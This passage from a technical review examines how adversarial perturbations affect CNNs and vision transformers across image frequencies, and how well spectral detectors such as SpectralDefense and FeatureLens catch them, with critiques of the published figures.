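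They concluded that the middle and high frequencies cause the misclassifications in CNNs and that filtering them out can effectively reduce the vulnerability. The second conclusion is too generous, because accuracy peaked at 40%, so even the best filter left about six in ten images misclassified, and the attacks were designed without taking the filter into account.

For three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), accuracy on attacked images also rose and then fell to 0%, but the damage began earlier. At low and middle frequencies, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore concluded that the damaging frequencies for ViTs are in the low and middle range.

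This comparison is weak when a model cannot recognise heavily blurred photographs, because the perturbation then has no accuracy to reduce. CNNs could show almost no low-frequency damage simply because they fail on blurred images, whether clean or attacked. Maiya and colleagues raised a similar objection to blurring experiments in general. Image preparation may also matter, because ViT-B/16 would cut a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image into only four patches unless it was enlarged first, and enlarging adds no fine detail.

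The second experiment avoids the problem of blurred images. Chen and colleagues took the frequencies inside the circle from the attacked image and those outside it from the clean one. If x is the clean image, δ the perturbation and L the low-pass filter, linearity gives

$$L(x+\delta) + (1-L)\,x = x + L\delta$$

The swapped image is the clean photograph plus the low-frequency part of the perturbation. The opposite swap gives the photograph plus the high-frequency part. Both swaps remove frequencies only from the perturbation, so the object in the photograph stays intact.

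The swaps confirmed that the middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage on an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The study included no swaps on transformers, so its claim about ViTs is based only on the low-pass test.

They also plotted the average log-magnitude spectrum of 1,000 clean images and their attacked versions. Attacks on the ordinary model raised the high frequencies most. Attacks on the adversarially trained model raised high frequencies less and low and middle frequencies more, but their high-frequency magnitudes still exceeded those of clean images. An attack can therefore fool a model through low and middle frequencies and still leave a high-frequency trace. None of the plots is labeled as showing a ViT, so they do not establish at which frequencies attacks on transformers are visible.

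### Filtering only the perturbation

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) filtered perturbations for both convolutional networks and vision transformers on ImageNet. They ran 40 steps of PGD, computed the DCT of the finished perturbation, kept only its low or only its high frequencies, and added the result back to the clean photograph.

As the attack radius (the perturbation budget) rose from 0.001 to 0.01, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 3.3% under the high-pass attack (the paper's table lists 47.7% as the starting value), but only from 75.0% to 59.0% under the low-pass attack. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 33.4% under the high-pass attack and from 71.9% to 55.8% under the low-pass attack. The following accuracies are for the larger radius, about 2.6/255.

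| Model | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d (CNN) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S (CNN with features borrowed from transformers) | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16-Res (transformer fed by a ResNet) | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| T2T-ViT-14 (transformer that first merges neighbouring patches) | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
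| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |

Low frequencies reduced the accuracy of the ResNet and ViT-B/16 by similar amounts, but high frequencies harmed the ResNet far more. ViT-B/16 still lost more accuracy to high frequencies than to low ones, which at first sight contradicts Chen and colleagues.

The contradiction arises at least partly because the bands differ in size. The low-pass filter kept 32×32 of the 224×224 coefficients, or 2%, and the high-pass filter kept 192×192, or 73%. Neither kept the remaining quarter, which represents waves that vary slowly along one side of the image and quickly along the other. It is therefore reasonable to compare two models under the same filter, but not the two filters on one model. For ViT-L/16, the low band did nearly as much damage as the high band, although it had only a thirty-sixth as many coefficients.

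The two hybrid transformers behaved like CNNs. Shao, Shi and colleagues suggested that the added modules learn high-frequency patterns, such as edges and lines, that recur in the training images. This fits Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding that small shared filters make high frequencies available to a network. Knowing that a model is a transformer is therefore a poor guide to its damaging band, since much depends on how it first processes the pixels.

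### Attacks confined to a band

Filtering a finished perturbation understates what an attacker could do with the remaining frequencies, because PGD did not know that it would lose the others. Maiya and colleagues built the restriction into the attack instead. Each step of their method, DCT-PGD, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels.
2. Take its DCT and set every frequency outside the chosen band to zero.
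3. Transform the result back into pixels, take the sign, and move each pixel by the step size in that direction.

One study measured how accurate ResNet-18 models remained when attacked at each of the 64 DCT frequencies in turn. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against normally trained models, while low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training left the ranking of frequencies much the same and improved accuracy across the spectrum. Repeating the test with wider frequency bands and AutoAttack gave the same trends.

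The CIFAR-10 result agrees with the swap experiment, which also used CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommended that research on adversarially trained models in general focus more on low and middle frequencies. The ImageNet results support that advice for a different reason, because the gradients Maiya and colleagues measured there were already strongest at low to middle frequencies before adversarial training.

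The perturbations are not fully confined to their band, because the sign operation moves some of a low-frequency perturbation's power into high frequencies (about a fifth for a single wave). Some "low-frequency" attacks may therefore succeed partly because of high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where high frequencies do the most damage to normally trained models, this would make the difference between bands look smaller than it is. The version of DCT-PGD that limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm does not use the sign operation, so its perturbations stay inside their band.

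Maiya and colleagues also removed frequencies from the training images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band (frequencies 0 to 15) lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting almost all of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. Models trained on larger photographs thus depend far more on low frequencies, which an attack can exploit. Maiya and colleagues add that people cannot see the low-frequency perturbations on these datasets, contrary to an earlier claim that such perturbations would be obvious.

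### Attacks on magnitude and phase

All these attacks start from changes to pixels. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that this puts CNNs at a disadvantage, because standard attacks tend to insert high-frequency noise. They wrote an attack that can change an image's magnitudes M, its phases φ or its pixels:

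$$X' = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{M\,\delta_{\mathrm{mag}}\; e^{i(\varphi+\delta_{\mathrm{phase}})}\right\} + \delta_{\mathrm{pixel}}\right)$$

In the main tests, the attack optimised one of the three δ terms at a time to raise the model's error while keeping the attacked image close to the original. Kim and colleagues compared attacks by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the image changes less. At 40 decibels the typical pixel change is about 2.5/255, and at 50 decibels about 0.8/255.

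Of the pixel, magnitude and phase attacks, the pixel attack was the strongest against two ResNets, while the phase attack was the strongest against ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and Swin-B. Once the attacks were strong enough to succeed on most images, transformers resisted the pixel attack at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to the magnitude and phase attacks. DeiT-S, which was trained partly on the outputs of a CNN, behaved more like a ResNet. A version trained without those outputs was more vulnerable to phase changes.

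In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the phase attack distorted mainly high frequencies when aimed at ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies when aimed at the other models. The ResNet-50 result is more informative because it occurred despite the attack's bias towards low frequencies. Shifting the phase of a wave by an angle θ changes its coefficient by 2|F| sin(θ/2), where |F| is the coefficient's magnitude, so the same angle produces a much larger change at low frequencies, where images have more power.

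When Kim and colleagues allowed phase changes only at high frequencies, the attack on ResNet-50 was more effective than when they allowed changes across the whole spectrum. On ViT-B, the attack was least effective when limited to high frequencies and most effective with the whole spectrum.

The ResNet-50 result shows a limit of the method. An attack that can use every frequency can produce any perturbation that a frequency-restricted attack can, so with a perfect optimiser it would never do worse. Similarly, a pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can, so if it does worse against a ViT at the same image quality, its optimiser has missed effective perturbations. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ViT features changing direction sharply as pixel values change along a straight line, which misdirects the pixel attack's search. The features change more steadily along the path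 of the phase attack. On this account, ViTs appear more robust than they are partly because the usual search misses effective perturbations.

Two further experiments tested how much the models rely on phase. In one, Kim and colleagues reduced all magnitudes by 90%, and ViT-B still classified 85.6% of images correctly. This is limited evidence of reliance on phase, because the reduction only dims the picture to a tenth of its brightness. The other experiment combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these combinations to the class of the phase image and 0.3% to the class of the magnitude image. For ResNet-50, the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%, so it assigned nearly all the combinations to other classes. The recombination test supports the conclusion that transformers rely more on phase.

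A pure phase attack could evade detectors that use only magnitudes, because it changes magnitudes only through the clipping and rounding of pixels. Kim and colleagues did not design their attack to evade detection. A later section covers attacks designed for that purpose.

### Are transformers harder to fool?

Some researchers have reported that transformers are more robust than CNNs, others that they are about equally robust, and others that they are more vulnerable. Differences in the attacks they used explain most of this disagreement.

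Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, found ViTs more robust than CNNs in most tests, and concluded from a frequency analysis that ViTs rely more on low-frequency features. The minimal-distortion attacks needed larger perturbations to fool ViT-B/16 than to fool ResNet-50, about 48% larger for DeepFool and 26% larger for Carlini-Wagner. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons often use a small CNN and a transformer that has more than three times as many parameters and was trained differently. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and accuracy, and trained both for the same number of epochs.

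| Study | Attack | Budget | Accuracy left, ResNet-50 type | Accuracy left, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues | PGD | 0.3/255 | 13.7% | 36.4% (ViT-B/16) |
| Benz and colleagues | PGD | 3/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% (ViT-B/16) |
| Shao, Shi and colleagues | AutoAttack | 0.26/255 | 13.2% | 39.8% (ViT-B/16) |
| Shao, Shi and colleagues | AutoAttack | 2.6/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% (ViT-B/16) |
| Bai and colleagues | AutoAttack | 0.26/255 | 17.8% | 22.1% (DeiT-S) |
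| Bai and colleagues | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% (DeiT-S) |
| Bai and colleagues, after adversarial training | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 26.4% | 35.5% (DeiT-S) |

Transformers are more robust than convolutional networks at perturbation budgets of about a quarter of a brightness step. If pixel values start at whole steps, saving the image in an 8-bit file rounds such changes away, so these attacks work only if the attacker can feed unrounded pixel values to the model. At three or four steps, both kinds of model fail completely. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) likewise found attacks with full access to the model extremely effective against ViTs, at budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

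Training accounts for some of the remaining difference. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 26.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DeiT-S kept 35.5%. When Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, its accuracy rose to match DeiT-S's.

The claims are therefore compatible. Standard pixel attacks need slightly larger perturbations to fool transformers, but transformers without adversarial training still offer no protection at ordinary perturbation budgets. They are also more vulnerable than ResNets when a strong attack directly changes magnitude or phase.

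### Moving a detector from CNNs to transformers

A detector tuned on CNN attacks will have to detect different perturbations on a ViT, because attackers have little reason to reuse CNN perturbations there. Benz and colleagues made BIM attacks on one model with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on another. Attacks made on ResNet-50 raised ViT-B/16's error rate from 9.3% on clean images to only 17.7%. Attacks made on ViT-B/16 were more effective against ResNet-50, raising its error rate from 7.0% to 31.7%.

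A change in the damaging band does not by itself make the detector fail. Signed attacks change most pixels by nearly the full budget, so at a given budget, attacks on a CNN and on a ViT add similar total power. But in the worked example, the rise in power at 112 cycles would shrink from 12% for a perturbation with a flat spectrum to about 4% for a signed perturbation with a purely low-frequency gradient. A threshold set for the 12% rise would miss many attacks that produce the 4% rise, although some trace would remain.

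Ortega Caro et al. and Paul and Chen found opposite differences between the spectra for ViTs and CNNs, so a detector tuned on CNNs could lose signal on a ViT in one setting and gain it in another. Perturbations for ViTs might also carry a different kind of mark. In a toy problem with one image per class, Benz et al. saw square patches in the perturbation for a ViT and repeated stripes in the one for a CNN. A grid of 16-pixel patches in a 224-pixel image would produce peaks at multiples of 14 cycles per image, but two toy images are weak evidence that ordinary attacks leave such a grid.

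In experiments on transformers, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, divided each image's high-frequency DCT energy by its low-frequency energy and compared the distributions of this ratio for clean and attacked ImageNet photographs. The ratio depended on the size of the perturbation, not on whether the attack succeeded. Only FGSM with budgets of about 8/255 and 16/255 shifted the distribution clearly. PGD with a budget of 2.6/255 reduced ViT-S/16's accuracy from 81.4% to 6.5%, more than FGSM did at 8/255, yet its ratios looked almost the same as those of clean images, as did those of Carlini-Wagner attacks.

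Lemarchant and colleagues interpreted the ratio's drift towards 1 under FGSM as a sign of extra low-frequency energy. But if clean photographs start well below 1, as their spectra would suggest, the drift means extra high-frequency energy. That would be consistent with a visible band that depends mainly on the photograph and only partly on the model.

Detectors trained on attacks against transformers can do much better than this ratio. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a classifier that uses frequency features tied to positions in the image. Against PGD on ImageNet, its accuracy was 91.1% for ViT-B/16 and 97.3% for Swin-B, compared with 95.4% for a ResNet and 81.2% for VGG-16. Attacks on the transformers were evidently no harder to detect than attacks on the CNNs as a group. But the published precision and recall imply false-alarm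 rates of about 11% for ViT-B/16 and 3% for Swin-B, well above the 1% that Carlini and Wagner ask for.

No one seems to have published a direct test, in which a spectral detector is trained on attacks against CNNs and run unchanged on attacks against ViTs. In the closest test of the position-based detector, it was trained on attacks against VGG-16 and tested on attacks against two other CNNs. Accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 99.9%, but the setting was easy because the images were face photographs and the same perturbation was applied to every image.

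Some detectors that use a network's internal features have been tested across architectures. *USAD* (2026) reports strong detection when the attacker targets a Swin transformer and the detector takes its features from a ResNet-18, although the detector judges 50 images together. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that work on CNNs are hard to transfer to ViTs because the architectures differ so much, so they built their detector on transformer features. Among transformers, *ViTGuard* (2024) found that a detector using attention maps transferred less well to two ViT variants than one using the token from which the model predicts the class.

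An operator who replaces a CNN with a ViT should therefore retrain the spectral detector on attacks against the new model and remeasure its miss rate at the relevant perturbation budgets. The false-alarm rate on clean photographs will stay the same only if the detector and its threshold are unchanged.

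## Spectral detectors tested on known attacks

A detector can learn from examples how attacked spectra differ from clean ones, even though it has no clean original to compare with each image it checks. Researchers usually create the examples by attacking a collection of images, then train a classifier to separate the attacked images from the originals. All the results in this section come from static tests, in which the attacks were not adapted to the detector. The next section covers adaptive tests.

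### From an image to a score

InputMFS, the simplest of the SpectralDefense detectors, needs only the image and no access to the network under attack. Harder and colleagues built it for CIFAR-10's 32×32 images. It works as follows:

1. Compute the DFT of each colour channel separately, which gives 1,024 complex coefficients per channel.
2. Keep the magnitude of each coefficient and discard the phase.
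3. Write all 3,072 magnitudes as one list in a fixed order, so that each position always represents the same wave in the same channel.
4. Do this for clean images and for their attacked versions, and train a logistic regression on the lists.
5. Compute the score of each new image and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold.

The score is an estimated probability that the image is an attacked one:

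$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j m_j)}}$$

Here m_j is the j-th magnitude, and training sets the weights w_j and the constant b. Some weights can be negative, so the detector can compare the highest frequencies with slightly lower ones. This comparison probably cancels some of the variation between photographs that would otherwise hide a small rise in power.

Harder and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network with five methods. FGSM, BIM and PGD had a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. They kept only images that the network had classified correctly and that the attack then changed, and paired each with its clean original. This gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10, of which they held back a fifth for testing. They trained a separate detector for each attack. The miss rates and false-alarm rates below are calculated from their reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers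 of clean and attacked images.

| Attack | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Miss rate, CIFAR-10 | False-alarm rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.5% | 2% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 94.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 95.1% | 7% | 6% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 62% | 47% | 40% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.1% | 54.8% | 49% | 42% |

InputMFS detects fixed-budget attacks well but hardly detects minimal-distortion attacks at all. Perturbation size is enough to explain the gap, since an FGSM perturbation can have hundreds of times more power than a DeepFool one. Even for PGD, the false-alarm rate is several times the 1% that Carlini and Wagner ask for. A stricter threshold could lower it but would also miss more attacks.

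The choice of classifier mattered little for FGSM. Logistic regression reached 98.1% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 97.8%. Naive Bayes, which ignores relationships between magnitudes, reached 93.9%. At this budget, FGSM therefore changes individual magnitudes enough to be detected without relying on a subtle pattern across the spectrum.

The InputMFS detector transferred well between three fixed-budget attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD. Trained on FGSM, it reached an AUROC of 97.3% on BIM and 97.5% on PGD. Trained on BIM or PGD and tested on FGSM, it reached at least 99.7%. Harder and colleagues also tested a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a network's internal features lie from those typical of each class. Its AUROC fell to 20% when it was trained on BIM and tested on FGSM. The InputMFS results cover a narrow range of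 attacks, because all three use the sign operation and had the same budget. Between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, InputMFS reached only 55% and 59%, and the study did not test transfer between these two attacks and the fixed-budget ones.

Replacing the magnitudes with phases reduced detection to between 50.5% and 52.8% for every attack. A logistic regression can use a phase only if attacks push it in a consistent direction, and there is little reason to expect this. A wave's phase depends on where objects are in the picture, so it varies widely among clean photographs.

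### The middle-frequency claim

Harder and colleagues also trained detectors on parts of the spectrum and concluded that adversarial attacks are "rather a mid-frequency issue". They divided the 32 index values of the DFT into four ranges, and the middle two gave by far the best detection. But under their definition of the DFT, the middle indices do not represent middle frequencies.

The reason is that the DFT's indices run up to the highest frequency and back down. On a row of 32 pixels, the wave with index 31 is

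$$e^{-2\pi i \cdot 31 n/32} = e^{2\pi i n/32}$$

for every pixel n, which is a wave of one cycle running in the opposite direction. Index k therefore represents a frequency of k cycles up to k = 16, and 32 − k cycles after that. The table gives the AUROC for each range, with the frequencies that its indices represent.

| Indices | Cycles per image | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0 to 7 | 53.8% | 50.3% |
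| 8–15 | 8 to 15 | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| 16–23 | 16 down to 9 | 98.5% | 62.6% |
| 24–31 | 8 down to 1 | 59.0% | 50.7% |

On this reading, almost all the signal is in the upper half of the frequency range. The symmetry of the scores fits this well. In an ordinary image, coefficients at mirrored indices have equal magnitudes, so the first and last ranges contain nearly the same information, as do the two in the middle. If the indices ran steadily from low to high frequencies, there would be no reason to expect this symmetry.

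The informative indices would represent the lowest frequencies if the detector shifted its spectra to put zero frequency in the centre, as software often does. The paper's plots appear to be shifted this way, since it describes their corners as high-frequency. A shift in the detector is unlikely, however, because the paper's formula and algorithm include none, and because a perturbation adds least relative to the image at low frequencies. With or without a shift, the results would not single out the middle frequencies. The ranges are also too wide to tell whether 8 to 11 cycles matter more or less than 12 to 16.

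### Spectra of feature maps

For the attacks that InputMFS missed, Harder and colleagues used the network's internal layers. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, each a grid that records where in the image one of the layer's filters responded. The detector computes the DFT of each map in several chosen layers and joins the results into one list for the classifier. LayerMFS uses the magnitudes and LayerPFS uses the phases, and both require access to the network.

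On CIFAR-10, LayerPFS reached an AUROC of 92.2% on DeepFool and 93.3% on Carlini-Wagner, compared with 80.3% and 77.7% for LayerMFS. On CIFAR-100, LayerMFS did better, with 91.0% and 93.0%, compared with about 84% on both attacks for LayerPFS. LayerPFS also scored about 90% on CIFAR-10 when trained on either attack and tested on the other. LayerMFS scored 33.1% when trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DeepFool, which means it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones.

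These results are much better than those of InputMFS, but they may have little to do with a frequency fingerprint in the image. Detection of DeepFool improved steadily with depth, as the following AUROC values for CIFAR-10 show.

| Layers of VGG-16 | DeepFool, magnitudes | DeepFool, phases | BIM, magnitudes | BIM, phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (starting with the image itself) | 62.1% | 52.2% | 97.5% | 60.6% |
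| 10–14 | 67.0% | 60.8% | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| 25–29 | 88.7% | 87.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 35–39 | 93.1% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 40–45 | 94.8% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

By layers 35–39 there is hardly any spectrum left to analyse. The five layers together contain 10,240 values, and VGG-16 has 512 maps in each layer at that depth, so each map is a grid of only 2×2. If its values are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its DFT consists of

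$$a+b+c+d,\quad a-b+c-d,\quad a+b-c-d,\quad a-b-c+d.$$

All four are real numbers, so each phase can only be 0 or 180 degrees and records only a sign. A detector that reaches 92.7% with this information relies on which features are active and roughly where. It may be detecting the unusual mixture of two classes' features that DeepFool leaves in an image by stopping as soon as the label changes.

Methods without a Fourier transform did comparably well. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector reached 84.6% on both minimal-distortion attacks, less than LayerPFS. It reached 95.3% and 94.7% on the same attacks on CIFAR-100, more than either spectral method. Harder and colleagues did not train the same classifier on the untransformed feature maps, which would have shown what the DFT contributes.

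The result also failed to carry over to another network. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) tested the magnitude versions on a WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual CNN, using eight datasets made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a collection of celebrity faces. Even with feature maps, the detectors missed between 36% and 58% of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, and their overall scores were close to chance. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on SpectralDefense, so unfamiliarity with the method probably wasn't the cause. However, they used fewer images (1,500 per attack) and no phases. For now, the evidence that feature-map spectra can reveal minimal-distortion attacks comes from one network and two datasets of small images.

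### AutoAttack at smaller budgets

Lorenz and colleagues mainly studied AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank models. They trained random forests and logistic regressions on the same Fourier magnitudes and found AutoAttack very easy to detect at the standard budget of 8/255. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 128×128 pixels, the random forest detected 99.3% of the attacks from the input image alone.

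This figure is one minus the miss rate, so it contains no information about clean images. We can recover the false-alarm rate from the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error. If the test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with miss rate m and false-alarm rate a, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-m)}{2 - m + a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{2(1-m)}{F_1} - 2 + m.$$

Lorenz and colleagues report an F1 of 85.5% and a miss rate of 0.67%, which together imply a false-alarm rate of 33%. On CIFAR-10, where the F1 was 96.3% and the detector missed no adversarial images, the implied false-alarm rate is 8%.

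The assumption of equal numbers of attacked and clean images seems safe. Nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 attacked test images. With that many, the ImageNet figures correspond to 298 attacks caught and almost exactly 99 false alarms. In another row of the same table, a logistic regression missed no DeepFool images at 128×128 and had an F1 of 66.67%, the score a detector would get by flagging all the images in a set of 300 attacked and 300 clean ones.

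A false-alarm rate of 33% would make the detector useless as a filter in most services. If attackers have altered one image in 1,000, the detector will catch that image almost every time but also flag about 330 clean ones. At CIFAR-10's rate of 8%, it would still flag about 77 clean images for each attacked one. The version with feature maps does far better on the same ImageNet images. Its false-alarm rate is about 3% with a random forest and about 1% with logistic regression, or roughly 33 and 13 false alarms per attack.

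Lorenz and colleagues then repeated the AutoAttack tests at smaller budgets. The table gives the random forest's results, with false-alarm rates derived from the F1 scores as before.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, input image: missed / false alarms | ImageNet at 64×64, input image: missed / false alarms | ImageNet at 64×64, feature maps: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0% / 8% | 4% / 39% | 0% / 1% |
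| 4/255 | 0.3% / 16% | 19% / 42% | 0% / 2% |
| 2/255 | 10% / 28% | 40% / 47% | 3% / 9% |
| 1/255 | 26% / 38% | 55% / 46% | 6% / 16% |

At 1/255, detection from the ImageNet images was no better than guessing, yet the attack still fooled the unprotected network nearly every time. An attacker who only wants to change the label such a network assigns therefore does not need the standard budget. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack's success rate fell to 94% at 2/255 and 56% at 1/255.

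These results provide little evidence about two of AutoAttack's four components: FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works, and Square Attack. AutoAttack runs its components in order and passes on only the images on which the previous ones failed. On an undefended network, the first component, a form of PGD, should fool the model on almost every image, so FAB and Square Attack would contribute very few images to the test set. The table is best read as a test of PGD at four budgets.

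Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because a simple detector would stop it in practice. Their measure, success rate under detection, multiplies the attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate. It ignores false alarms, so a detector that flags everything would give every attack a score of zero. Their argument is stronger for the feature-map detector, which had a low false-alarm rate on ImageNet. The argument has had some influence on later work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, mentions AutoAttack's detectability when explaining why it measures robustness with FGSM and PGD instead. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests, however, FGSM and PGD were about as easy to detect as AutoAttack.

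### Image size and perturbation size

Fixed-budget attacks became easier to detect as images grew. On ImageNet photographs at 32, 64 and 128 pixels, the random forest missed 12%, 4% and 3% of PGD attacks, respectively, when it used only the input image. This is probably because the change per pixel stays the same while the number of frequency components grows, so the detector can average over more of them. DeepFool attacks did not become easier to detect as images grew.

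The type of photograph mattered more than its size. At 32×32 pixels and a budget of 8/255, the false-alarm rate for AutoAttack was 8% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on ImageNet. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on other photographs, even ones of the same size.

Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, report an even larger drop, from 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% on ImageNet. Their detector is a CNN that receives maps of each image's Fourier magnitudes, Fourier phases, and local entropy, which measures how random the pixels around each point are. The two percentages in their summary come from different attacks as well as different datasets, but the full results separate these two factors.

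| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| PGD | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | 72.6% | 51.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.6% | 50.7% |

Most of the drop in detection comes from the change of attack. FGSM and PGD were nearly as detectable on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were already hard to detect on CIFAR-10 and were undetectable on ImageNet.

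Shah and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to image size. In a larger image, a minimal-distortion attack can spread its effect over more pixels and change each one less, which is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about small changes adding up. Shah and colleagues' image-quality measurements support this. On ten ImageNet photographs, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 30.6 decibels for FGSM, 40.1 for PGD, and 51.1 for both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Each 10-decibel increase means a tenfold fall in the perturbation's power, so the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations had about a hundredth of the power of FGSM's. They changed a typical pixel by about 0.7 of a brightness step. If spread evenly over all frequencies, such a change would add about 0.1% to the example photograph's power at 112 cycles.

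However, the two tests differed in more than image size. The ImageNet detector was trained and tested on 1,000 photographs in total, compared with 8,000 for CIFAR-10, and the attacks targeted Inception-v3 instead of VGG-16. With so few examples, a detector might miss a faint mark that a larger training set would reveal.

The study also qualifies Harder and colleagues' result for phases. Shah and colleagues' CNN, given only the phases of ImageNet photographs, detected FGSM with 93.4% accuracy and PGD with 90.9%, so fixed-budget attacks do leave a trace in the phases. A perturbation may disturb the relationships between phases without pushing any of them in a fixed direction. A CNN could detect this because it can compare neighbouring phases, whereas a logistic regression weighs each one separately. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the phases were as uninformative as the other inputs tested.

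Shah and colleagues failed to detect the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, so they tried to remove the perturbations. They used the same three maps to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones. After this reconstruction, Inception-v3 correctly classified 72% of the DeepFool images and 69% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

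Recent detectors combine spectral measurements with other image statistics, or reduce the spectrum to a few numbers. *FeatureLens* does both. Nine of its 51 features come from the Fourier spectrum, including the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies and the spectrum's entropy. Another 39 describe brightness gradients, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of clean images.

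The reported accuracy is far higher than in the 2021 studies. With XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, FeatureLens reached 99.75% on FGSM, 99.85% on PGD and 99.7% on Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner figure contradicts every result so far in this section. Better features could partly explain it, but this is doubtful because accuracy was only 86.8% on adversarial images meant to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests, which had a budget of 16/255. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation is normally much smaller than that and should be harder to detect.

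The smaller training set for the vision-language test, 800 images, may account for some of the difference. The Carlini-Wagner attacks may also have used unusually strong settings, or the clean and attacked images may have differed in some other way, such as resizing or file format. A classifier could learn that difference instead of the attack, much as a detector once learned the black borders of MNIST digits. A simple check would be to pass the clean images through the same processing with the perturbation set to zero and see whether the detector flags them.

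FeatureLens also shows why AUROC can overstate a detector's practical performance when the attack changes. The XGBoost version, trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images, had an AUROC of 99.3% but an accuracy of only 89.8%. Its scores still ranked attacked images above clean ones almost perfectly, but the threshold from training was wrong for the new attack. An operator who doesn't know which attack will come next cannot correct the threshold in advance.

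*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* avoids training altogether. Its score divides the energy of an image's brightness gradients by the total energy of its pixels:

$$T = \frac{\sum |\nabla x|^2}{\sum x^2} \approx \frac{\sum_f (2\pi f/N)^2\,|F(f)|^2}{\sum_f |F(f)|^2}$$

Under the approximation on the right, T for an image N pixels wide is a power-weighted average of squared frequency, so a perturbation spread over high frequencies raises it. In the simplest version of the method, FGSM with a budget of 16/255 raised T from 0.023 to 0.094 on the photograph of peppers. PGD raised T only to 0.045, even though it made the network much more confident in its wrong answer.

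The paper does not test the score on a collection of clean photographs, and variation between them could easily exceed these differences. For example, a clean photograph with the idealised spectrum from the first section and an average brightness of 0.5 would have a T of about 0.17, well above the score of the attacked peppers. A threshold high enough to classify this photograph as clean would miss both attacks. T measures fine detail from any source, so it differs between photographs of smooth peppers and gravel as well as between clean and attacked peppers.

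*DE-FIVE* (2026), a detector of malicious images aimed at vision-language models, is based on the opposite premise, that attacks on CNNs weaken high frequencies. The most recent test shows that attacks can either strengthen or weaken them.

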